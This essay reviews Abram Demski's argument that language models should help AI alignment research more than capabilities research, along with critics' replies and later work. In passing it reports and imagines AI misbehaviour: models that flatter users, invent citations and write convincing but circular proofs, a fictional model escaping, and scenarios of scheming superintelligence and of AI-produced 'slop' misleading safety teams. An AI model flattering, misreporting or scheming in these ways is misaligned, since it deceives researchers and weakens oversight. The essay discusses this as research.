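# Abram Demski's "LLMs for Alignment Research: a safety priority?"

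## What Demski found language models could and could not do in 2024

Large language models (LLMs), such as Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT-4, are AI systems trained to predict text and then trained further to answer requests. In *LLMs for Alignment Research*, Abram Demski (2024) argued that these models should help safety research more than they help research that makes AI more powerful, and that developers should treat this as a safety priority in itself. He published the post on 4 April 2024 on the AI Alignment Forum, a website for technical discussion of AI safety. The proposal grew out of his own experience with models, which had become useful to him for programming but gave him what he called "garbage" when he tried to talk to them about his research.

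### Demski's field

At the time, Demski worked on the agent foundations team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that describes itself as working on the gravest dangers from AI smarter than people (MIRI, 2024). The team looked for mathematical theories of agency, decision-making and trust between agents. MIRI closed the team in mid-2024. Demski reported this that August in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* and said he expected to continue the same research.

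Agent foundations is a branch of conceptual alignment research, which asks what it would mean for an AI to be safe or aligned (roughly, to have aims that people would endorse). Its practitioners work mainly by argument and mathematics and run few experiments on models. They spend much of their effort clarifying common terms that are not yet defined well enough to build on. Demski's profile at MATS, an AI safety mentoring programme, lists agency, optimization, trust, meaning and understanding among the concepts he tries to clarify, and describes this as "deconfusion" research (MATS, *Abram Demski*).

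Demski's best-known work, the series *Embedded Agency*, written with Scott Garrabrant, is about an agent that is part of the world it reasons about. In the instalment on delegation, Demski starts from the fact that such an agent is made of parts and may not be clever enough to achieve its goals. It can therefore improve itself, make tools or build a successor, but then it has to decide whether to rely on something more capable than itself.

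The "tiling agents" research programme, which Demski described in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, addresses the same problem. It studies when an agent that can modify itself will preserve certain desirable properties, such as those that keep it safe. When a reader asked whether "tiling" meant something like accurate copying, Demski answered that the difficulty is trusting something at least as intelligent as yourself, not copying it. You cannot predict its behaviour in detail, so your trust has to rest on general principles, such as an understanding of its goals. Progress consists mostly of finding the conditions under which such trust is justified, and the researcher has to invent the definitions as well as prove the theorems.

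Capabilities research makes AI systems more powerful, for instance by finding better training methods, while safety research aims to keep those systems from doing harm. The line between them is not sharp, and Demski called the dichotomy "somewhat fraught" in a footnote to his August post. His argument still needs it, because it concerns differential progress, which is how fast safety research advances relative to capabilities research. On this view, if a tool doubles the speed of both, researchers will have done the same amount of safety work by the time AI reaches any given level of capability, but they will have less time to use it.

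### The story behind the worry

Demski opened with Gabriel Mukobi's (2023) short story *Scale Was All We Needed, At First*. Mukobi imagined how AI might run out of control within about a year, but called the story a hasty vignette and said most of its guesses would probably be wrong. The story is a briefing at New Year 2025 for the director of a week-old federal institute. Over the previous year, AI companies have learned to train language models to pursue goals and then put them to work on AI research.

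By August of that fictional year, one company has automated about half of its AI research and is moving twice as fast as before. If models do a share *f* of the work instantly, the remaining work takes 1 − *f* of the old time, and the speed rises by a factor of 1/(1 − *f*). Automating half the work therefore doubles the speed, and automating nine-tenths multiplies it by 10. In the story the share climbs past 90%, and by December the company's progress is dozens or perhaps hundreds of times faster than human labour alone would allow. Safety research has not advanced as quickly. Its tools for examining the inside of a model work on systems the size of GPT-3, which dates from 2020, but cannot detect deception in the far larger models companies now run. On 26 December the company announces that its most advanced model has escaped.

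In April 2024, Demski considered the existing situation "disturbingly close" to one in which language models speed up capabilities research with no matching gain for safety. His evidence was the difference between asking a model for help with a program and asking it for help with a theory.

### Programming compared with mathematical philosophy

When Demski programmed with a model, it might well write junk at first, but he would point out the problems and it would try again until the code worked. When he did not know the programming language or software library well, this could be faster than writing the code himself, because the models were at least moderately familiar with everything. Conversations about theory did not improve with correction in the same way, and he could talk at length without getting anything he could use.

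Demski admitted that this was not a perfect experiment for comparing help with capabilities to help with safety. But he thought the two tasks were similar in an important way, since both involve translating natural language into a formal specification. A programmer starts from something like "list the customers who have not ordered this year" and ends with code. Someone doing mathematical philosophy might start from "this agent has good reason to trust that one" and end with axioms from which theorems follow. He thought the main difference was the formal language being translated into. If so, it is odd that a model would be useful for only one of these tasks.

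Demski found that, by default, both Claude and GPT-4 agreed enthusiastically with whatever he said and summarised his points back to him, without adding new ideas or useful criticism. This is especially harmful in a field where researchers often have no experiment to show that an idea is wrong and must rely on colleagues' objections instead. When Claude did attempt structured reasoning, it was usually wrong, and Demski described it as "based more on vibes than logic". When he asked for papers on a very niche topic, the models usually invented references, which were plausible enough that he often could not tell they were fake until he searched for them.

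Most of this experience came from versions of Claude before Claude 3, which Anthropic had released only a month earlier. Everything else he had tried seemed worse, including GPT-4, which he found less useful for his purposes than Claude 2. His first conversations with Claude 3 went somewhat better, but he added that it had presumably improved at programming by a similar amount. If so, the gap he was objecting to, between two kinds of help, would remain.

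### Why theory might be harder for the models

Demski had put the puzzle to several people, and the post includes three of their reactions with his answer to each. One was that if a model could do this kind of work, "we would all be dead", apparently because a machine able to reason well about alignment would already be intelligent enough to be dangerous. Demski replied that people of a similar mind would have made the same prediction about programming a few years earlier. The comparison is fair in showing that people are poor judges of which tasks require a dangerous machine, but it does not show that philosophy is as harmless as programming turned out to be. Much of his case depends on the other part of his reply, a suspicion that there were ways to make models more helpful to safety research in particular without advancing their other abilities very much.

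The next reaction was that the models had probably seen far less mathematical philosophy than code in training. Demski thought this might be an important factor but was not sure. A commenter on *LLMs for Alignment Research* was more confident, writing that alignment is a highly specialised field with little relevant training data, and pointed to the AI Safety Chatbot as a partial solution. It used retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model answers with the help of passages fetched from a document collection. The collection included articles explaining AI safety, forum posts above a minimum score and research papers. Fine-tuning, which means training the model further on a smaller, selected set of examples, was apparently also planned. The chatbot ran on GPT-3.5 at the time and was likely to move to Claude 3. Demski was keen to try it with Claude 3 and said it was very much what he had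 been advocating.

Such a tool may not answer much of his complaint. Someone involved in the project expected it to be useful at first mainly for accessing existing knowledge. Retrieval should help with invented references, since the model can draw on real documents. But Demski objected mainly to flattery and bad reasoning, and a model can retrieve the right paper and still agree with everything its user says about it. A shortage of data might explain those faults too if the models lacked examples of researchers finding flaws in each other's arguments. Such exchanges are published less often than finished papers, and a library of articles would supply few of them.

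The third reaction was that mathematical philosophy is simply harder than programming. Demski accepted this as a partial explanation and asked what makes it harder, given how much the two tasks have in common.

One plausible answer is that code is much easier to check. A programmer can run a program to see whether it works, and an error message often shows where the fault lies, so Demski could steer a model towards working code even in a language he barely knew. A bad definition of trust produces no error message, and proof assistants, which are programs that check every step of a formally written proof, can confirm only that a theorem follows from its axioms, not that the axioms capture what people mean by trust. So in theoretical work Demski had to find each mistake by thinking the matter through, and by then he had done most of the work himself. If this is right, the two translations are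 alike, but the theoretical one lacks the easy checking that made the programming go well.

Demski gave another possible explanation in a footnote, one that complicates his argument. He wrote that models are more useful to beginners than to experts, citing *Generative AI at Work*, a 2023 working paper by Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond on customer-support staff. An experienced programmer can already write the kind of code a model can, with fewer errors, while a novice has much more to gain. By the same reasoning, models are probably much more helpful to people new to AI safety than to experienced researchers. Demski may therefore have been observing only that he was, in his words, "a worse programmer than I am a safety researcher".

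If that is the whole explanation, it also weakens the worry he began with. Most capabilities researchers at the leading companies are expert programmers, so they would have found the models of early 2024 about as disappointing for their hardest problems as Demski found them for his. The models would then not have helped capabilities research much more than alignment research. The footnote does not settle how much of the gap comes from the user and how much from the task. Reports from strong programmers who were new to alignment theory would help to show this, since they might have found the models more useful for alignment theory than for programming.

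### How good the evidence is

Demski acknowledged that he had no systematic experiments to report, "just a general feeling", and he called for a more systematic study of what models could and could not do for safety research. The post contains no transcript of a failed conversation about theory and no list of tasks, so readers cannot judge whether the answers were as bad as he found them or whether another user would have got better ones. The models he described are also long out of date.

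One commenter noted that Demski had not given his prompt and asked what it was. Demski replied that he was not much of a prompt engineer. He would generally "babble" for many pages about a topic that interested him, occasionally pressing enter, skimming or ignoring Claude's response because it was bad, and carrying on. Sometimes he explicitly asked Claude to do something, such as organise the ideas into a coherent outline or turn them into mathematics, but he still found the results mostly boring and bad.

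The commenter answered that long conversations with a model had never worked for them on any subject. They usually asked one question, then rephrased it and asked for a fresh answer several times, and they found models useful for vague technical questions that way. This suggests that some of the failure lay in Demski's method, since a model given pages of loosely connected thought and no question can do little except summarise and agree. But the method doesn't explain all of the failure, because Demski's explicit requests went badly too. The same commenter advised him to name a concrete task that Claude could not possibly do and challenge people on Twitter to prove him wrong. Demski agreed that it would be good to make a more concrete claim, but said that he no longer really used Twitter and invited the commenter to pass on his complaints there.

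Another suggestion was to paste an alignment paper into a base model and see how the model continued it. A base model is trained to predict text, without the further training that turns it into an assistant, so in principle it should produce fewer of the eager-to-please answers that Demski disliked. He said he had tried something similar by writing the beginning of a paper he wanted to read, but the model's continuation was not good enough to be interesting. He did not say which model he had used, and if it was an ordinary assistant, the suggestion remained untested.

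Another commenter found it plausible that training data is scarce for conceptual work, but pointed out that many people who try to improve safety also do large amounts of "relatively normal work" in machine learning, mathematics and other fields. The commenter granted that the post was mainly about uses specific to alignment. Still, a model that speeds up programming also speeds up the experiments of safety researchers who program, so its usefulness for code doesn't help capabilities alone. Even if Demski's complaint is entirely accurate, his experience is evidence of an imbalance in conceptual work. How far that imbalance extends to safety research as a whole depends on how much of the research is conceptual and how much the rest can achieve without conceptual work. The bottleneck to progress in AI safety, Demski wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, was still confusion about the relevant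 concepts, including human values, and a tool that only made experiments faster would not resolve that confusion.

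## The remedy: models that collaborate and learn from expert feedback

Demski thought researchers should keep trying to work with models even if their first conversations had gone badly. In *LLMs for Alignment Research* he reasoned that GPT-4 was already so widely used that the world had taken a gamble on its safety. Researchers could therefore use it without adding much to the risk, provided they were cautious and kept it out of "the driver's seat". He listed some obvious things to try, including better prompts, fine-tuning for alignment research, and connecting a model to a proof assistant so it could turn parts of a conversation into axioms and proofs. He also had a more specific vision, which began with a complaint about what AI companies were training models to do.

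### The nervous intern

Companies mostly fine-tuned their models to take a prompt and return an answer. Demski compared the result to a nervous intern in the first week, who hurries off to write a report before anyone has finished asking for it. Demski's brother once told Microsoft's Bing chatbot something like "I'm thinking about making an RPG" (a role-playing game) and got back a reasonable list of things to think about. But he already had a specific game in mind and hadn't finished describing it. Bing would have helped more by first asking what kind of game he wanted.

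Later research supports the complaint. According to *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025), an earlier analysis of conversation logs had found that humans were 15 times more likely than models to ask follow-up questions. For *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026), researchers gave models tasks with a known number of missing facts and rejected any answer given before the model had asked that many questions. The models did better under this rule and asked more questions than it required, which the researchers took as a sign of an ability that models don't use by default.

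Collaboration also requires using the answers to questions well. In *Clarification Is Not Enough* (2026), fine-tuning made two models much better at deciding when to ask, but answering correctly after clarification was at least as large an obstacle. A model might question Demski carefully about trust and still reply with bad reasoning.

Demski gave three reasons why the industry favours autonomy. Autonomous tools are often easier to train, since a model that generates whole pictures needs only a collection of finished art, while a tool for altering pictures may need examples of alterations, which are harder to get. They are easier to conceive of, because "push a button and it does what you want" describes the whole product, whereas the designer of a collaborative tool has to know how experts work. They also appeal to the people who control budgets. Demski's brother, a programmer, had a boss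 who couldn't wait to press a button and get the code he wanted, but the brother worked with the code every day and could see what was wrong with the idea.

For programming, the boss has turned out to be more right than Demski's account suggests. Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, wrote in *Alignment is not solved* in January 2026 that Claude Code was producing almost all of the team's research code. A year earlier, people had written most of the team's code by hand. The case against autonomy is now strongest for work that nobody can check quickly, including the theory Demski cares about.

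### Increasing what people can do

Demski traced part of the bias to the safety field's own idea of alignment. In the most familiar version, an aligned AI learns human values and then acts to satisfy them as well as it can, which makes it autonomous by design. The best-known alternative is corrigibility, roughly an AI's willingness to let people correct it or shut it down. But Demski noted that even some of corrigibility's strongest advocates thought progress on it had stalled.

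A couple of people Demski talked to had moved to a different view, which he called capabilitarianism, that aligned AI systems are those that increase human agency. The name comes from the capability approach in philosophy and economics, which judges how well people's lives are going by what they are able to do and be. It is unrelated to capabilities research. To illustrate the view, Demski contrasted social media, which keep people scrolling, with wikis, which people consult for their own purposes. He drew the same contrast between a state that makes its citizens' decisions for their own good and one that helps them make informed decisions themselves.

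He admitted that this idea was less clear than value alignment, but thought there were fewer ways for it to go wrong. The vagueness is a problem for a general theory, because a tool that lets one person do more can limit what others can do, and someone has to decide whose agency counts. The idea is easier to apply to a research assistant, which should leave the researcher with a better understanding of the problem rather than just a long document they have not thought through.

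### Using AI to speed up what?

Demski was criticizing the plan in OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023). The company gave itself four years, and a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then, to learn how to control AI systems much smarter than people. It would first build "a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher" and then use vast amounts of computing power to scale up the work. AXRP's podcast episode *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), an interview with the project's then co-leader, introduced the plan as building a trustworthy AI researcher and using it "to solve the rest of the problem".

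Demski thought an automated researcher was the wrong end goal, though he did not suppose that OpenAI wanted to remove people altogether. If your main approach to alignment is to use AI to accelerate alignment work, he wrote, you are "solving for X in the equation 'use AI to accelerate X'". Substituting the plan itself for X gives "use AI to accelerate using AI to accelerate alignment work", and you can repeat the substitution indefinitely without learning what the work consists of. He compared this to a snake eating its own tail. He proposed that language model developers should make their models useful to researchers whose main approach to alignment is something else.

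Demski's own research programme would qualify. One of the two motivations he gave for it in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* was to understand when people can justifiably trust an AI system. He would need to answer that question whether or not a language model could help.

OpenAI's plan was more detailed than the equation suggests. To align the first automated researcher, the company planned to have AIs help people evaluate other AIs, study how models behave on tasks that people can't supervise, and search automatically for bad behaviour and for problems inside the model. It would also deliberately train misaligned models to test whether its methods caught them. But the plan did not specify what the automated researcher would then have to discover. Michael Dickens put the objection more bluntly in *Alignment bootstrapping is dangerous* (November 2025), writing that companies with such plans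 "are admitting defeat on solving the alignment problem" and relying on AI to solve it for them.

Leike starts from much the same admission. In 2022 he proposed a "minimal viable product" for alignment, meaning an AI aligned well enough to speed up aligning more capable ones. He argued that humans might not be able to find a full solution unaided, and that judging an idea is often easier than having it. Critics replied that a system trained to produce proposals that look good to reviewers will also learn to fool them. Defenders answered that people who can't recognise a good proposal will have trouble adopting one from a human too. In *Alignment is not solved* Leike added that if humans could work out how to align a superintelligence, so could a human-level automated researcher, and that human researchers could follow its work because it is in their own field. On this view, nobody needs to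 know X beforehand as long as people can recognise it.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examined that condition in a 2025 essay in his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?* He noted that people mock the plan as getting AIs to "do our alignment homework", while hardly anyone complains about getting them to do our cancer research homework. He focuses on how people check the results. For some work, they can check whether a score goes up. In ordinary science, researchers have to interpret their results, but they can run another experiment or check the mathematics. In conceptual research they can only think and argue, and Carlsmith considers the human record there fairly weak, with persistent disagreements that are hard to resolve.

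Carlsmith would therefore automate the checkable kinds of alignment research first. Large amounts of that research could then help people judge conceptual work, for instance by testing ways for AIs to help people evaluate arguments, or by developing tools that examine a model's internals and show whether to trust it where nobody can check its output. In the first stage, then, X means experiments like those safety researchers already run. Carlsmith was cautiously optimistic that people could build an AI as good as the top human alignment researchers without major untestable conceptual advances, though he assumed that a safe superintelligence would require more conceptual work.

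The first stage has begun to look practical. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner had teams of Claude Opus 4.8 agents try to reduce ten faults in small models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents read the literature, devised training methods and tested them for up to 48 hours. On all seven faults for which experienced researchers had also submitted ideas, the agents' best method beat the best human one. The comparison favors the agents, since the humans could not revise their ideas after seeing results and the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 attempts. More awkwardly for Demski, agents that started from a human researcher's idea did no measurably better on these tasks than agents that chose their own direction. But the team had chosen faults that public benchmarks already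 measure, and agent foundations has no such benchmarks.

In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argued that even experimental work depends on judgements that no benchmark can settle. Someone has to decide what a good score implies about a model that nobody can safely test in the situations that matter most, and how much several results prove together if they share the same weakness. Automated research could therefore produce a convincing but badly wrong safety assessment even if the AI wasn't trying to deceive anyone. Leike conceded that Anthropic had made little progress on hard tasks of this kind despite working on them for a good part of 2025. He added that his team spends only a very small fraction of its time on decisions based on research taste. That is not very reassuring, because a quick decision can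 determine whether months of work were worth doing.

Demski's alternative is weak on speed. Carlsmith argues for automating alignment research because AI may soon do capabilities research very fast, leaving "slow, scarce humans" too little time to make the results safe. Mukobi's story describes this situation, and Demski's remedy keeps those humans in the research process. A commenter on *Alignment research requires strong consequentialist reasoning* distinguished doing alignment research from assisting it, as Google Docs does, and remarked that nobody would call a 20% productivity gain a "plan" for alignment. Demski could agree, since he expects the plan to come from the researcher. But if AI makes capabilities research many times faster, help on that scale won't let alignment research keep up.

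### Engineers, researchers and small corrections

Demski's main practical proposal was to pair safety researchers with engineers who work on generative AI. The engineers would build tools to speed up the research, and the researchers would test them and give feedback. The partners could be two individuals or two organisations. The researchers bring their own approach to safety, so automating safety research can't become the entire approach. Demski also thought that most of the benefit might come from an assistant that served many safety researchers, something like a wiki for the field. Experts would curate both its answers and how it conducts research conversations.

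Carlsmith wants to automate the research, but the practical obstacles he lists seem to support the pairing. He mentions the scarcity of training data and of experts who can give feedback. He adds that AIs tend to be better at tasks for which someone has done the "shlep", his term for the tedious work of building the right interfaces and fixing the faults.

Demski's idea of feedback rests on his view of hallucination, the usual word for a model's inventions. He suggested thinking of a language model as a very good prior over what humans might say, where a prior is a set of probabilities held before seeing a particular piece of evidence. A model that invents a reference can predict what such a reference looks like, including who might have written it and roughly when, so it has done quite well at imitating human text. It lacks the fact itself, and the way to correct a prior that lacks a fact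 is to update it on that fact.

Thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons are poor tools for collecting expert feedback. A researcher can use them to tell the company that a list of references was bad, but not which one was false or what should replace it. Demski also disliked the attitude behind the buttons, that the AI should learn to please its users. He wanted researchers to correct specific passages and the model to remember the corrections, through its prompt or fine-tuning. Researchers would teach it facts, such as real citations, and habits, such as how much to write.

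Demski believed that a fairly small amount of text could be enough, though he found no recommended dataset sizes in a quick search. A source he trusted had told him privately that models with more than about 40 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) tend to use new knowledge even in conversations that the training examples didn't cover. As far as he knew, individuals and small groups could at the time afford to fine-tune models of around 8 billion parameters, but not those large ones.

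His favourite example was Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training a model with AI feedback based on written principles. Whenever he discussed an alignment problem with Claude, it tried to present Constitutional AI as the solution. Its arguments were sometimes incoherent, but Claude clearly recognised the method as an idea about alignment. Demski believed that Anthropic had only meant to teach the model some basic facts about itself. In a footnote he wondered whether Claude had picked up the human habit of defending one's own background, or had merely inferred that anyone who explains a method at length probably favours it.

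A commenter thought the enthusiasm was "basically trained-in directly", because the AI feedback teaches a model to love its constitution. Demski answered: "But not intentionally. It was an unintentional consequence of training." Both can be right, but the commenter's explanation weakens Demski's use of the example. If the enthusiasm came from all of the AI feedback, it doesn't show that a few facts about Constitutional AI were enough to produce it. The example is still a good warning that training can have unintended effects, which is why Demski wanted tools to search for them.

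### Correcting an invented citation

The tool he sketched would let an expert make a correction and see its effects before accepting it. Suppose a researcher asks for papers on when an agent can trust a more capable successor, and one of the five references in the reply does not exist. The researcher would start by highlighting that reference, but this requires knowing that it is fake, which can be hard to spot. Bowkis and colleagues expect this to get harder, because training on human approval leaves behind the mistakes that reviewers are least likely to notice.

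A box then opens with several corrections written by the AI and space for the researcher's own. The model that invented the reference may well invent its replacement, so the researcher has to look up the real paper. If there isn't one, the best correction is a statement that the model can't name such a paper.

Next the AI suggests amendments to its constitution, the written principles that guide it, to catch the same problem in future. "Do not cite this title" is too narrow to help with the next invented title. "Never cite a paper you have not looked up" would stop a model without a search tool from citing even famous papers. The researcher might choose "Say when you are unsure that a reference exists", but this works only if the model can tell which references it is unsure of. These principles also don't supply the missing paper, so the tool would have to store that fact separately.

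The system now generates examples of how the model would behave under the amendment. The researcher might find that the model adds a warning to every reference, including the four real ones, and revise the wording until the warnings appear only where they should. The preview can miss effects in conversations that nobody thought to sample. For example, someone checking whether Claude could explain who made it might not have asked about other approaches to alignment, and so might have missed its strong bias toward Constitutional AI. If the preview only adds the amendment to the prompt, later fine-tuning on the amendment may also change the model in ways the preview didn't show.

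Developers can find some side effects after training. Leike reported that Anthropic had traced much of Claude Opus 4.5's awareness of being tested to one dataset, and that the model was less aware of tests and better behaved after the company removed that dataset. But Anthropic could inspect its model's internals and training data, which an outside researcher using a feedback box usually can't do.

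Finally, the researcher accepts the amendment. In a shared assistant, other experts will add their own amendments, and some will conflict. These conflicts won't only be about citations because, as Carlsmith points out, researchers disagree about which existing alignment research is any good. Demski acknowledged that the tool also takes a lot of expert time, and the field has few experts.

### Answers a researcher can follow

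None of this works if the researcher can't understand what the model has written. In *Superhuman Articulacy as an LLM Safety Target* (2026), Dylan Bowman argued that models communicated poorly relative to their abilities as agents. They invented jargon, changed their terms from one line to the next and wrote as if the reader had followed every step of their work. Bowman had to ask one coding agent what it meant by a "3-submission backtest budget". One likely cause is that the AI judges that grade models in training often see the entire record of a task, so a model has little reason to write a final message that is clear on its own. In a follow-up, *Inarticulacy by default*, Bowman maintained that models need to communicate well before people can safely hand alignment research over to them, because otherwise safety staff will receive reports they can't follow and approve them whenever their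 measure of alignment goes up.

Bowman proposed a public test of clear writing that developers could compete on, and treated truthfulness as a separate matter. A commenter objected that, in the cases that matter most for safety, writing can be clear without being truthful. A test of clarity would reward a model for clearly stating a welcome falsehood as well as an unwelcome truth. The Claude that Demski used agreed with everything he said, and clearer writing would not have made it more useful to him.

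People who replied to the follow-up were less worried. One expected companies to fix the problem as they fix other product faults, and another said models had become much better over the past year at explaining proofs on settled topics. A third found that Claude Opus 5.5 explained simple subjects better than earlier models but still struggled with complex systems. Agent foundations has few settled topics, so it may be one of the last fields to benefit.

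## Whether help can be made to favour safety over capabilities

An assistant that reasons well about trust between agents would probably reason well about other things too. A commenter on *LLMs for Alignment Research* pointed out that people planning data centres or researching reinforcement learning (training an AI by reward) would also like a model that could work with them on complex topics. The commenter doubted that Demski's plan differed much from the automation he was criticising. To the commenter, both seemed to amount to building very generally useful AI and having "the good guys" use it first, though Demski wanted a slightly different mix of general skills.

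### Demski's answer in 2024

Demski disagreed, and he answered separately for each part of his proposal. His main idea was to train models on feedback from safety researchers. He expected this to improve the help those researchers get in particular, because the extra feedback would focus on their work. The project would also explicitly aim to check that this advantage lasted.

Demski also proposed better tools for giving feedback, and he accepted that people could use them in any field. But companies already had to decide when a model should help and when it should refuse, and he thought better tools would make that problem only somewhat worse. They might even help, since a developer can use them to teach a model what not to do. He was more worried about training models to work with proof assistants, which he regarded as a general capability, and he conceded that the commenter's description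 fitted it.

Demski's claim about feedback is convincing for facts, since a corrected reference on agent foundations is of no use to someone planning a data centre. It is less convincing for flattery and bad reasoning, the faults he complained about most. A researcher who teaches a model to find the flaw in a definition of trust may also be teaching it to find the flaw in a new training method. Demski believed that what a large model learns in fine-tuning spreads well beyond the training examples, which would make such skills hard to keep within one field.

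Another commenter asked about models built to collaborate with people and increase their agency, but with no special limits on helping capabilities research. The commenter feared that the result would still be bad, because such models might multiply everyone's efforts equally and people put more effort into capabilities than into safety. Demski agreed and said he wanted these systems to have a specific emphasis on safety research.

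A tool that speeds up safety and capabilities research equally doesn't change which finishes first. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that safety researchers need 1,000 more days to learn how to make a superintelligence safe, and capabilities researchers need 900 days to build one. A tool that doubles both groups' speed reduces these to 500 and 450, so the safety work still finishes too late. It also leaves less time for anything the tool can't speed up. On the old schedule, governments that needed 600 days to negotiate a treaty would finish before the superintelligence was built, but on the new one they wouldn't.

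### Proofs that were convincing and wrong

Ten months later, in February 2025, Demski returned to the subject in *Anti-Slop Interventions?*. AI slop is a rude name for AI output that looks good at first glance but is wrong or empty. Demski had kept trying to use models in his research. They were obviously improving, but he still found them useful only as a sounding board and often didn't read their replies. When he asked for a solution to a technical problem, he would get a plausible proof that assumed its own conclusion in one of the steps. For example, one step in a proof that an agent can trust its successor might be that the agent accepts whatever the successor concludes.

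Claude 3.5 was the first model whose proofs briefly fooled Demski. The proofs from o1, an OpenAI model trained to reason at length before answering, looked more convincing, and their holes took him longer to find. He had not yet tried its successor, o3, but early reports that it made things up led him to expect more of the same.

Demski found it strange that, given a hard problem, the models reached the conclusion with a clever argument that didn't work. They could discuss established mathematics fluently, which he thought should be about enough skill to write valid steps, so he would have expected them to write mostly valid steps and then fail to reach the conclusion. He wasn't sure why this didn't happen, though he suggested in a comment that training was bringing out convincingness, flattery and motivated reasoning (arguing towards an answer chosen in advance).

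One of Demski's colleagues predicted that o3-pro, a more powerful version of o3, would make mistakes so subtle that Demski would need a team of mathematicians to find them. Demski answered that he could ask for a version of the proof that a computer can check, and count it as a failure if the model couldn't produce one. But passing that check wouldn't show whether the proof's definition of trust was a good one.

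### How a company could accept a false solution

An argument by John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, led Demski to think slop might be more than a nuisance. In *The Case Against AI Control Research* (January 2025), Wentworth criticised research on keeping an AI from doing serious harm even if it deliberately tries to get around its safeguards. He thought such scheming by the first AIs able to transform research was a fairly small part of the danger. In his median path to disaster, a company uses one of these AIs to work out how to align a superintelligence, and the AI produces slop. The alignment team can't test the proposal on a superintelligence without risking everyone's lives, and it has experience only with weaker systems, so it mistakes the proposal for a solution. The company then builds something it can't control.

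Wentworth described several variations. The AI might flatter the team by finding clever arguments that its favourite ideas will work. Or a researcher might ask the AI to attack its own proposal and get reassuring arguments with fatal loopholes, because arguments that satisfy these particular researchers are much easier to find than a real solution. The team might also examine the AI and correctly conclude that it isn't scheming, but the proposal could still be wrong.

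To avoid this, Demski wanted models to be "coherent" in a broad sense, and gave four examples. A model's values should guide it when it is programming, not only when someone asks it about morality. If it knows something in one conversation, it should know it in others. It should care more about valid reasoning than about reaching an answer, and be eager to correct its mistakes. It should also recognise the limits of its knowledge. A model with these last two qualities might write three valid steps of a proof and then admit that it can't find the fourth.

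He thought current models had no natural way to detect those limits, because they have only one set of probabilities, for what text comes next. A model might give a low probability to every possible surname because it lacks information about who wrote a paper, or to every possible opening word because there are many good ways to begin a sentence. The probabilities alone don't show whether the model lacks information or there are many suitable wordings.

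Demski suggested starting from logical induction, a mathematical theory of how a reasoner can assign probabilities to statements it hasn't yet proved or refuted. Unlike models like o1, the theory offers certain guarantees about the reasoning process. He thought these ideas could plausibly improve modern AI, but he didn't explain how to apply them. He also said that several people he knew had long thought this was dangerous to try, because it might speed up capabilities research.

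One commenter considered most of the listed properties to be basic skills of any good researcher, and guessed that, given enough money, AIs could beat any benchmark made for them in the next year or two. That would be good news about slop, but it would weaken the case for safety researchers to do the work themselves.

### A change in the aim

Demski presented *Anti-Slop Interventions?* as a continuation of his 2024 post, but he dropped an important part of its position. In 2024 he wanted models to help safety research more than capabilities research. In the later post he called work against slop very probably dual-use and expected it to speed up capabilities, but was still inclined to recommend it.

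A commenter asked Demski how less sloppy models would avoid leaving the same gap between safety and capabilities, with even less time to react. He answered that it was too simple to put safety and capabilities on a single scale and try to maximise the lead of one over the other. He was more concerned with how many mistakes people make along the way. He thought less sloppy AI would help everyone make fewer mistakes, while sloppy AI would persuade many people to make more.

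Demski compared the companies to a reckless teenager who is likely to run off a cliff sooner or later. You can offer the teenager magic shoes that increase speed but also improve reaction time, perception and even wisdom. Demski thought this was a tough call, but he would hand over the shoes if he cared more about the teenager reaching adulthood than about how long the teenage years lasted. The comparison depends on the shoes improving judgement enough to make up for the speed, which his critics doubted.

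People working on AI control face the same problem. In the comments on Wentworth's post, a reader asked Buck Shlegeris, a leading advocate of control research, why techniques for getting useful research out of AIs wouldn't speed up work on superintelligence just as much. Shlegeris replied that this objection could be raised against anything that gives AI developers more options, though that didn't make it wrong. He still thought it was a good bet to develop methods that let companies get the same benefit from AI more safely. The reader thought the objection applied to most alignment plans that don't include a pause in AI development.

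### The story of the two worlds

When another commenter asked for a concrete example of something worth publishing, Demski described a scenario he called extreme, in which somebody invents a form of "belief propagation" for language models. Information that a model can use in one context would then be available to it in almost all the others where it matters.

In World A, the inventor keeps the invention secret to avoid advancing capabilities. Two years later, GPT-7 produces safety measures that are inadequate but superhumanly convincing, and they become the standard approach. By then nobody would notice the invention amid the noise. The companies use these measures to build a few more generations of AI, the resulting superintelligence turns out to be a schemer, and humanity dies.

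In World B, the inventor publishes, and the method replaces the existing way of training reasoning models. GPT-7 assesses its own safety proposals realistically, and good arguments win much more often than bad ones. AI advances faster than in World A, but much more safely.

The commenter thought belief propagation was too close to the core of AI capability to publish. They preferred to hope that GPT-7 was not yet very good at AI research, share the idea with a few trusted people, and take it to the companies if they made a serious attempt at alignment near the end. They thought an inventor could get a company's attention by showing a more than tenfold efficiency gain on a small model. Demski thought this plan was doomed because training would become even more expensive and outsiders would find it harder to do anything significant, so anyone hoping to persuade the companies eventually should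 start early.

Demski acknowledged that the story assumes an unrealistically good invention. It also assumes the invention improves GPT-7's judgement about safety before it makes AI too powerful to control. The story explains why someone might accept faster progress in return for better judgement, but it gives no reason to think a real invention would offer such a good trade.

### Whether slop is just weak AI

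The most persistent critic in the comments on *Anti-Slop Interventions?* said that Demski's argument wasn't coherent. In the critic's view, an AI that produces slop is more or less one that doesn't work very well. If its ideas about safety sound good but fail, its ideas for improving itself should fail too, so it couldn't help a company build a superintelligence. Calling for less slop would therefore just mean calling for more powerful AI.

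Demski replied that a company can quickly test whether a change to an AI helps in the short term, but the long-term effects are much harder to check. Suppose an AI suggests 100 changes and 95 of them do nothing. The company can easily discard those and keep the five that raise its test scores. If one of the five also makes later models better at hiding their mistakes, nobody may notice for several generations. An AI can therefore be good enough to speed up its own development while still giving bad advice about where that development leads.

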